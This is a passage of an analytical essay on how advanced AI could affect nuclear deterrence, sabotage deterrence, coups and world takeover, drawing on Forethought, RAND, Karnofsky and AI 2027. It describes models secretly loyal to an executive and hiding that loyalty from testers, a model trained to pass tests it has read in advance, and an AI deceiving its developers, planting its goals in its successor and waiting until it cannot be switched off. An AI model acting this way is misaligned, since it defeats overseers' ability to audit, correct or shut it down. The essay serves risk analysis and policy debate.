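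AI might eventually make submarines easier to detect. Pruet and colleagues consider a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century's worth of ordinary research, while navies would still be receiving submarines designed on the assumption that sensing would improve at the old pace. They offer this as an illustration and do not predict dates. Even a century of research would help only if submarines leave a trace that sensors can distinguish from the rest of the ocean.

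Pimpale makes the most detailed case that a strike could become feasible. His scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and requires AI that can do most programming and routine office work, and a country with a clear lead over its rivals. It does not require superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He estimates that such a country would need two to five years to build the sensors, weapons and defences. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he describes a first strike that could begin and end a war between great powers within hours.

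Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, interviewed two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who think deterrence will probably survive, a question they had taken up in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. An attacker would have to find the hidden weapons, disable the command networks or stop the remaining missiles, and do it reliably enough to risk its own cities. Winter-Levy and Lalwani still think AI could make the nuclear world much more dangerous by encouraging arms races and riskier postures and by leaving leaders less time to respond.

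The two sides partly agree. Pimpale accepts that preserving some ability to retaliate is usually easier than defending against retaliation, but he expects a country with better AI to keep producing new countermeasures faster than its rival can. That depends on how quickly research turns into equipment. An AI system can propose a thousand sensor designs in a day, but somebody has to test them at sea, and Pimpale warns that experiments will limit the pace. Pruet and colleagues quote the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, who says that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

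A defender would also notice many of the preparations. Nobody can launch 100,000 interceptors in secret, and a government that saw them going up could keep more submarines at sea and its missile trucks on the move. Deterrence between the largest nuclear powers looks likely to hold for the next few years. This is much less certain if one country gains a several-year lead in AI and can also build things quickly.

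### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this incentive to keep the peace. They argue that a rival on its way to superintelligence threatens other states' survival, whether it keeps control of the AI and uses it against them or loses control of it. They expect states to sabotage such a project, and argue that if every state expects this, none will openly bid for dominance. They call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM.

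Sabotage could begin with covert interference that spoils the training of a model and end with physical attacks on data centres. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that the two work differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. (A strike of that kind is a form of preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later.)

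The threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. Wildeford and Delaney argue that states often can't. A government could hide a data centre underground or spread the work over many sites, and even an open project might not reveal how dangerous its AI was. Progress also comes in small steps, none of which looks like the moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily, and that security at most AI companies is poor enough for foreign intelligence services to get in. They propose a specific red line called *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves.

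That addresses the worry about hidden buildings better than the worry about what happens inside them. Heat from a data centre shows that the computers are running, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. Companies already use AI in their research, so AI could take over the last of the human work without any change visible from outside. Spies or agreed inspections might detect this, and Hendrycks and Khoja want both, but inspections need the suspected country's cooperation.

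Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, makes nearly the opposite objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects progress to be slow and uneven, with AI far ahead in some fields and behind in others, so no single threshold would justify a war.

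Both objections could be right about different futures. If AI progress is very fast, the threat of sabotage comes too late, and if it is very slow, no single step seems worth fighting over. MAIM works best in between, when an AI project becomes clearly dangerous some months before it can defend itself, but nobody knows whether progress will follow that path.

The most serious problem with sabotage is that it could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that letting the United States win the race is safer than attacking an American data centre. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

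Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without their proposal. They have a point, since a frightened government doesn't need a published theory to attack a data centre. They recommend gradually stronger interventions, continual talks about red lines, and some deliberate vagueness. As an example, they note that nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response.

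Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. This is hard to reconcile with their wish for early sabotage to serve as a warning, since a warning is of little use if its target doesn't know who sent it or why. A company whose training run failed might suspect China, a criminal gang or its own faulty chips. It might also suspect software acting without orders, which the July attack on Hugging Face showed is possible.

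Critics at RAND also ask why the threat would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a state towards less risky methods, and that guarding against sabotage would take money and time. This claim is more modest and more believable than the claim that the threat would prevent a bid for dominance.

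### An exercise and a plan to wait it out

Smith and colleagues at RAND tested how Americans might react to such a race in an exercise called Two Moonshots. As in Robot Insurgency, the players advised a US president. In the first turn, they learned that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that matches human abilities. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for support. RAND ran the exercise six times. The larger series included 52 runs of nine scenarios, by Girven's count.

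The players first had to judge whether either claim was true. They often wanted to help American companies with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving them access to classified data. Their advice on China depended mainly on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

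This is evidence of how some Americans reason under pressure, and only weak evidence about decisions in Beijing. But it shows how a belief about technology can change war policy. Players could reach opposite recommendations from the same intelligence report, and a false claim by a company could have pushed them towards a confrontation.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April 2026, proposes a way for the United States to get through the transition safely however it unfolds, without relying entirely on that belief. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The proposal draws on changes that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

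Mazarr's alternative is similar but adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would also try to stay near the frontier of AI, so that neither feared sudden defeat. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and a constant threat to attack first would have undermined that peace.

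The two approaches conflict most directly over protecting data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden them, so that nobody could gain from attacking them. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection combined with a refusal to negotiate as evidence of a bid for dominance. A Chinese official watching American data centres move underground might not be able to tell whether the aim was to deter an attack or to seek dominance. Relying on resilience is the safer plan if an AI lead turns into military power slowly, because there will be time to catch up. If the lead turns into power within months, a rival's resilience could make it impossible to stop.

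### Ruling without occupying

Pimpale thinks that if a state gained a decisive advantage and every other government knew it, a rival with no chance of surviving a nuclear war might give in without a fight. The dominant state could then enforce demands about things that are large, visible and easy to destroy. It could order other countries to dismantle their missiles and switch off their biggest data centres, then bomb any missiles that remained and any of those data centres still running. It could also close ports and stop rivals from launching satellites.

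It would have much less power over things it could not see from above. A stolen AI model fits on a few hard drives, and a laboratory that grows dangerous viruses can look like any other. Finding these would take inspectors, who need either local cooperation or soldiers to protect them. After the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft patrolled much of Iraq's sky, United Nations inspectors destroyed many of its weapons, and sanctions ruined its economy, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power until an invasion removed him 12 years later.

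Threats also have to be believable. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Few leaders would destroy a city over a rigged election, and the people rigging it know that. Precise AI-guided weapons would make smaller threats more credible, such as destroying one power station or killing one minister. But killing a minister would not make the successor competent or loyal, or keep the tax office running. To govern the country, the dominant state would need local officials willing to work for it, or enough police robots and surveillance to occupy the country without them and with fewer soldiers.

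## A small group using AI to seize a state

A government needs cooperation at home just as an occupying power does abroad. Soldiers have to follow its orders, officials have to collect taxes, and most people have to turn up for work. Anyone who wants to seize a state therefore has to win over, frighten or deceive many people. In an AI-enabled coup (level 4), which is still hypothetical, AI systems would replace many of those people.

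### Why coups have needed so many people

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other elites seized power by force, or the threat of it, more than 200 times, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Some of these coups needed few troops. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. In both cases, the rest of the army would have won a battle against them but didn't fight.

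In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the other officers to do. Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts. Few soldiers want to shoot their comrades, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how dangerous it is to pick the losing side. So officers try to join the side that seems likely to win, and that side wins because they join it.

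Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer slightly prefers the old government. Being on the winning side is worth 10 points to him if the government survives and 6 if the coup succeeds. Being on the losing side costs him 100 points. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, he does better by joining when

6p − 100(1 − p) > 10(1 − p) − 100p

This holds when *p* is above 51 percent. If he hates the plotters so much that even winning with them counts as minus 40, the threshold rises only to 65 percent, so his guess about who will win matters more than his opinion of the plotters.

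Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson describes two of the methods in Singh's book. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they call the generals together, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers can lose power if people won't cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so many people were unhappy with it.

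### Which of these people AI could replace

Forethought's analysis assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. AI hacking has advanced much further than robotics, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed.

Robot soldiers that follow one person's orders would remove the plotters' biggest problem, which is persuading soldiers that the plotters are going to win. AI systems in government offices could watch opponents, search for offences to charge them with, and censor the news. Human officials given the same work can do it slowly, resign or talk to journalists. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1,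 though current robots can't match people at most physical work.

The remaining humans would still care who was winning, and AI could help mislead them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. The message serves the same purpose as a broadcast from a captured radio station, and it comes from a source each officer already trusts.

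The plotters might not need to control most of the machines either. Davidson told AXRP that 10 percent could be enough if the other 90 percent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### AI loyal to one leader

An AI system is "loyal" to a leader if it carries out his orders even when they are illegal. A head of state could arrange this in public. Suppose that during a confrontation with a rival power, a president asks for military robots that obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers are supposed to do. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first if the two conflict. The army deploys them quickly because it fears falling behind. Later, the president orders the robots to clear a protest or surround parliament, and they obey.

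The president could say that nothing had changed, because today's military drones don't check whether an order is legal. But the people who operate those drones do check. Davidson thinks that a robot army under the president's sole control would clearly violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text, read line by line, would forbid it.

This path requires robots that can control a capital city and reliably obey, but not a superhuman strategist. Success in AI alignment would not prevent it, since the president wants perfect obedience.

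People outside the group would have many chances to notice the plan. Legislators vote on the money, officers write the requirements, and engineers see what the robots are trained to obey. The best time to refuse is before deployment, while the army still depends on people. But in a similar Forethought scenario about AI in government offices, a popular president pushes ahead despite media outcry and resignations, and the courts let him. The difficulty then is getting enough powerful people to refuse together, which is another coordination game.

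### Loyalties hidden during development

A company executive can't openly ask the army to obey him, so he would have to hide the loyalty inside the AI. Forethought describes how this could happen:

1. The company replaces most of its AI researchers with AI systems that follow management's instructions.
2. The chief executive tells these systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him.
3. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
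4. The army buys the company's AI, or defence contractors use it to design weapons.
5. The weapons pass their safety tests and work normally until the executive orders a coup.

The plan needs AI that can do AI research with almost no human help and can hide its loyalty from testers. In 2025, Forethought judged that developers could already train a model to deceive users about its intentions, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. Researchers can also plant a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave when it receives a rare input. A secret loyalty is harder to create, because the AI would have to work for its master in situations nobody had planned for.

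The plot is most likely to be discovered while humans still do much of the research. Employees could find the hidden training data or tell others about the plot. Davidson suggests that the team that shapes a model's behaviour might not need help from the team that tests it, if it could read the tests in advance and train the model to pass them. AI companies therefore have a reason to keep those teams' work separate. A stored copy of the model could still expose the plot years later, if someone examined it with better tools.

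Building a loyal army from a loyal model would also be hard. Davidson expects armies to use hundreds of specialised AI systems on different equipment. The hidden loyalty would have to work in enough of these systems to seize power, while contractors and military security staff looked for faults.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A few people could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI for themselves. A government might centralise AI development for national security and let only the president and a few officials use the most advanced hacking tools. Or a company whose AI speeds up its own research might pull ahead and give its newest model only to senior executives. Either group would probably want a version without the usual *guardrails*, the training and monitoring that make a model refuse harmful requests. They could use it to find weaknesses in military networks, design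 weapons, plan a political campaign or work out how to make the army's AI loyal to them. Davidson thinks the last of these is the most obvious use.

The advantage depends on having a large lead over everyone else and enough computers to use it. An AI system can work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American worker. If it also thought ten times as fast as a person, it could do a month of human thinking in a day. Davidson is less sure that AI will soon be good at long-term political strategy, because developers have little clear feedback to train it on. He expects it to become good at coding and mathematics earlier.

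The warning sign here is that people who should have access to the best model do not. Board members, auditors and legislators could ask who is using it and what the company's computers are working on. To find out what a leader had asked the model, though, they would need logs that he couldn't delete.

### Three routes to power

These advantages could support quite different kinds of coup.

| Route | How much force it uses | What it requires | Who could stop it |
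|---|---|---|---|
| Subverting the existing military | Armed units or machines take key buildings; little shooting if the rest stand aside | Widely deployed autonomous weapons, or officers who rely on one AI adviser | Military buyers and auditors beforehand; units that refuse to stand aside |
| Building a private force | Probably the most, since it has to defeat or kill defenders | Automated factories and a very large lead in AI | Inspectors and regulators, before the factories start making weapons |
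| An elected leader dismantling checks | Very little at first; police or robots against protesters near the end | Loyal AI in government offices, or far better AI for persuasion and legal planning than opponents have | Courts, legislators, officials and voters, while they still have power |

A plotter can subvert the military through its chain of command, through a hidden loyalty built into its AI systems, or by hacking. The plotter would have to hack many systems at once, which would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them with the same flaws. The plotter could then use some machines to impose martial law and switch others off.

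A private force is the least convincing route for now. In Forethought's scenario, the government tries to break up a very rich AI company, and the company's chief executive has his robot workers build an army of tiny drones to attack officials. Even Forethought considers secretly building an army from the start riskier and less plausible than converting factories the executive already has. Fighter plane manufacturers don't stage coups today, partly because they would need military pilots to fly the planes. Autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle, but someone would still have to build a great many without the government finding out.

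An elected leader gradually taking control is the most plausible route because it has already happened without AI. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades when its leaders began to weaken the courts and the legislature, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, though no single day marked the change. AI could make each step easier by letting a government enforce the law against its opponents more thoroughly, with fewer officials who might object. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would also depend less on its citizens. An army of robots might be useful only at the end, to convince people that protest was hopeless.

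### From one state to all the others

Most coups would leave other countries' governments in place. A dictator in a small country would have no more missiles or computers than the government he replaced. But a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could be a step towards control of all states. Forethought names the United States as the most likely example, with China possible later.

Davidson argues that a democratic America would probably not use an AI lead to dominate the rest of the world. Many influential Americans support trade and friendly relations with other countries, and competing AI companies would keep prices down for foreign buyers. A dictator could ignore the Americans who objected and force those companies to charge as much as possible. He would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. A coup could therefore make an attempt at level 5 more likely without making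 it much more likely to succeed.

### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that armies are nowhere near automated. Even in Ukraine, only a tiny share of the drones built in 2024 had AI. Forethought replies that competition could bring rapid change and that a coup needs control of only part of the army. That is reasonable about the future, but a robot coup isn't possible today. Software for headquarters has spread much faster than robot soldiers. In March 2026, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted the Washington Post's report that Anthropic's model Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it in the Iran campaign. So for the next few years, misleading human officers through their software seems a more realistic danger than replacing them.

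Parliaments, courts and opposition parties will have AI too. Davidson accepts that this would help against a plotter whose only advantage was clever advice, but it would help less against a president who controls what software the army's robots run. An opposition party's AI might explain how to stop him, but the party couldn't install it on the robots, and it would have no legal power to give orders.

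A plotter also risks losing power to the AI he relies on. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued that this should worry an executive who has just shown that an AI system can hide its loyalties. Even a 5 percent chance that the AI was pursuing its own goals might deter someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that companies may already accept a similar risk when they release a powerful model, and that their private tests might convince them it was safe. He agreed that a plotter would have to spread his AI through the army faster than he otherwise would, so fear of misalignment could make him hesitate. If the AI did turn on him, it might do so only after the coup had succeeded, too late to save the government.

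Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but calls the number "very made up". He reaches it by imagining a couple of uncertain steps with a 40 percent chance each, though two such steps would give 16 percent. He says adding the corporate and presidential routes together might raise the estimate further. The estimate shows that he takes the risk seriously, but it is too rough to support precise conclusions.

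### Safeguards against a coup

*Power concentration* means that a person, a small group or a single state gains control that others can no longer check. To prevent it, Forethought wants rules on how governments may use AI, several independent AI suppliers, and audits of models for hidden loyalties.

The proposed rules would require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. They would also prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations might need approval from several officers, and a stricter rule would ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. Such rules would be most useful against an open takeover by a president, because officials would have specific requirements to insist on before the military deployed these systems.

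Rules that require military AI to obey the law become hard to apply when a president and a court disagree about what the law says. A robot that always deferred to the court would let the judges stage a coup, and one that followed the exact wording of the law could be misled by a loophole that a human soldier would dismiss. Davidson and Filan also discuss whether machines could be too obedient to the law. The American colonies broke British law when they declared independence, and a robot army that always obeyed that law would have stopped them. Human soldiers decide such questions when they come up, but developers of military AI have to decide them years earlier, perhaps without realising it.

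Forethought also suggests a remote off switch, controlled by people and independent of the AI's judgement. The switch would avoid some of the legal questions, but a plotter who gained control of it could disable the units that might have stopped him.

Buying from several suppliers makes a secret loyalty less dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two companies has a 10 percent chance of selling AI with a secret loyalty. If the risks are independent, the chance that both do is 1 percent, and even then the two systems might be loyal to different people. The risks would not be independent if both companies had used the same AI to write their software.

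How the army divides the work between the two companies also matters. If each company's AI runs half the robots, a disloyal half could still seize the capital while the loyal half waited for orders. Davidson's other suggestion, to have one company's AI control each robot and let the other's shut it down, is better. However, a fault in either system could then stop the robot in the middle of a real battle.

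Audits are meant to address AI loyalties that rules cannot. Forethought wants independent auditors to have access to a model's internals, its training data, the code that produced it and that code's change history. An auditor who saw only the finished model's answers might miss a loyalty that would be obvious from the training data. Even full access might not be enough if the company's AI were much better at hiding loyalties than the auditors' AI was at finding them. Audits would also do little about a president who openly demanded loyalty.

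A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought argues that some, such as a supplier's contract terms, are hard for a leader to remove alone, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. In 2026, however, the US government pushed hard against a supplier's terms.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic let the US military use Claude, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told his department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, says he gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply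 chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not dictate how the military operates, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, while Anthropic maintained that AI was still too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued under two laws and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person".

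The appeals court's reasoning is relevant to coups, although neither case was about one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Forethought, however, wants military AI to be able to refuse at least illegal orders, and a model that can do this may sometimes refuse a legal order by mistake.

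"Any lawful use" doesn't permit a coup, but in practice it leaves the government to judge what is lawful, and a president dismantling checks on his power would usually claim to be acting within the law. The Pentagon's objection to company vetoes also has some merit. If an AI company could decide which operations an army may carry out, its chief executive would gain power over the state, and Forethought counts such executives among the most likely coup plotters.

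Legislation would be a better basis for limits than either side's contract. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticises Congress for leaving limits on surveillance to closed-door negotiations between officials and a company. A law could bind every supplier and every president, but a legislature would have to pass it while still independent enough to do so.

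Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, and two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). If the ruling stands, other AI companies will know that they can lose military contracts by insisting on limits, and the army could have fewer independent suppliers to check one another.

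## What an AI system would need to take control of the world

An AI system acting for its own ends would depend on computers that people own, power and repair, so moving against those people would put its survival at risk. By contrast, a general who seized a country with robot soldiers could still live there if the robots broke down. To reach level 5, control over all states, the AI system would have to remove the risk to its survival or keep people from acting until it was too late. No present system seems close to having this ability, but researchers disagree widely about how far off it is.

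### The jobs a takeover involves

The system would have to stay in operation, either because copies of it run on computers that no opponent can reach or because its owner sees no reason to switch it off. In *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month forecast, a misaligned system called Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data centre. Its developer keeps giving it more responsibility and is about to let it design its own successor, so it has little to gain by leaving. The main obstacle is early discovery, because people could then shut down the few large sites that house most of the computers.

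An AI system would also need money and computing power. A system with the skills of a good programmer could earn money legally and rent servers like any other customer. Banks and cloud companies could make this harder by checking who their customers are, though a human partner with a real name and address might pass the checks.

An AI system would need people or robots to act for it in the physical world. It could pay, deceive or threaten people, but any of them might go to the police. Today's robots are too clumsy for most of the work.

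Armed opposition would be a problem even for a very capable AI system, but the system would not have to destroy every army. It could succeed if soldiers followed orders that it had written, if their equipment failed, or if their governments thought resistance was hopeless. Missile submarines would be among the hardest forces to deal with. An AI system has no cities to lose, but its data centres and power stations are large and can't move. However, attacking the power stations would also harm the people who depend on them.

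Finally, the system needs electricity and spare parts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, debate when AI could do without people. Cotra defines *self-sufficient AI* as systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep growing in number if every human died.

An AI system would need electricity more urgently than new chips. A data centre stops very soon after it loses electricity, but its chips can last for years. If a fifth of the chips failed every year (an invented figure), about half would still work after three years and a tenth after ten. A system could therefore take control long before it had its own chip factory, as long as the grid kept running.

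An AI system could also leave people in their jobs. If the staff of a power station keep working because they need the wages, or because they don't know who is in charge, the system doesn't need to replace them. Cotra thinks a system would need to be self-sufficient to kill everyone, which is a more demanding goal than ruling everyone.

### Outnumbering people

Many arguments about AI takeover assume superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that systems no cleverer than humans could be enough, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Using figures from an earlier report by Cotra, he assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run:

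10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power that trained the model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each computer.

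The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. If each needed 100 times as much, there would be 3 million copies, which is still the size of a large army but no longer comparable to the human population.

Running 300 million copies would also take roughly 30 million chips, since a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could run about ten copies. At one kilowatt per chip, they would use 30 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Nobody could hide that much computing, and even 1 percent of the copies would need a very large data centre, with 300,000 chips using 300 megawatts. Most of the copies would therefore have to run in places that people knew about, doing what looked like ordinary work.

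Karnofsky accepts that people could attack the main server sites if they saw a takeover coming. He therefore expects the AI copies to need a "headquarters" first, meaning property where they can safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies could buy it in their own names, or the copies could use a company's servers while faking evidence that they still worked for it. He thinks the danger would remain even if people used AI sparingly. If there were few human-level systems and plenty of spare computers, one escaped system could multiply with little competition.

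He asks readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate against humanity and leaves aside why they would. He argues persuasively that superintelligence isn't strictly necessary. But 300 million copies working like remote workers would mainly help with earning money, research and hacking. They would still need some way to act in the physical world, for example to stop a tank.

### Turning weapons that already run on software

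Existing armies could give an AI system the military force it needs if they came to depend on AI. Karnofsky expects AI eventually to operate drones and military aircraft, which could make it fairly simple for a system to defend a piece of territory. A system could also influence armies through its advice. In *AI 2027*, the American AI convinces US generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the generals set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing.

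An AI system could take over much less of today's armies. A hostile system in headquarters software could mislead the staff, but it could not command most of the tanks, ships and aircraft.

An AI system could hijack civilian machines to make up for some of what it lacked. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker could one day take control of millions of robots, including self-driving cars and drones, through a software update. They worry most about robots that combine human-level AI with mobility, skilled hands and powerful onboard computers. They recommend building robots for particular purposes where possible, because a machine that can only deliver parcels is less useful to a hijacker than one that can do anything a person can.

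An AI system could cause severe, sudden damage by hijacking machines, but they would still need charging and repair, and their owners would want them switched off. The system would not gain lasting control unless it also held the facilities that keep the machines running.

### Working through human allies

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, looks for precedents in the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting and took him hostage there, and the Spanish later ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers,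 had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

Kokotajlo attributes these victories to a moderate lead in technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He concludes that a conqueror doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else put together. He suggests that in an AI takeover, humans with AI advisers might fight humans without them, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers of the winning side. He said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

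One objection is that these conquests owed much to smallpox. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés got a long way before disease became an issue, that it killed his allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. The point about Afonso is fair, but he captured ports and did not try to rule whole empires. The objection is stronger for the Inca conquest, since Pizarro arrived during a civil war and a devastating plague. Kokotajlo himself says that the cases prove nothing about AI.

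Another difference is that the Spaniards could live on local food, whereas an AI system would need electricity supplied by the people it was fighting, who could also try to switch it off. Kokotajlo also considers it important that the Aztecs had no experience of conquistadors. Governments and AI companies, by contrast, have already studied one large attack by AI agents and are watching for another.

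The conquests are most useful as evidence about how to recruit allies. Cortés' allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. A government that was losing a war might accept help from an AI system it did not trust. Recruiting allies requires no new weapons and few robots, so it is the least technically demanding route, but any ally could inform on the AI system.

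### Waiting until robots run the economy

In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an American company called OpenBrain has evidence that its AI system Agent-4 is misaligned, but a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each working at 60 times human speed, design a successor called Agent-5 and secretly make it loyal to Agent-4. Within a few months, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior US officials. It could plausibly attempt a coup then, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off.

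In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and directs human builders through their phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029, the two countries end their arms race by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed one. The replacement is a trick, because the new AI serves a compromise between the old AIs' goals. By 2030, the robot economy no longer needs people, and the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

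In *AI 2027*, governments give the AI system Agent-5 computers, factories and weapons because it's useful. It attacks only once it no longer needs those governments, so it never has to win a war against an alert enemy. The scenario doesn't depend on extraordinary powers of persuasion either. *AI 2027* claims that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

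That claim is hard to accept, because a typical lobbyist couldn't persuade even one of two rival governments to hand over its arms industry within a year, let alone help arrange it on both sides. The writers are more cautious elsewhere, saying that they are guessing about what happens once AI becomes more capable than the best humans, and comparing this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

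It is also doubtful that factories could double the economy in about a year. One reference point offered for this speed is a modern car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make the steelworks, chip plants and machine tools that another car factory would need.

Of the four routes, waiting deals best with the system's dependence on people, because the system attacks only once it no longer needs them. But waiting takes the longest, gives people the most time to notice, and requires robots far better than those on sale now.

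### The robots that exist now

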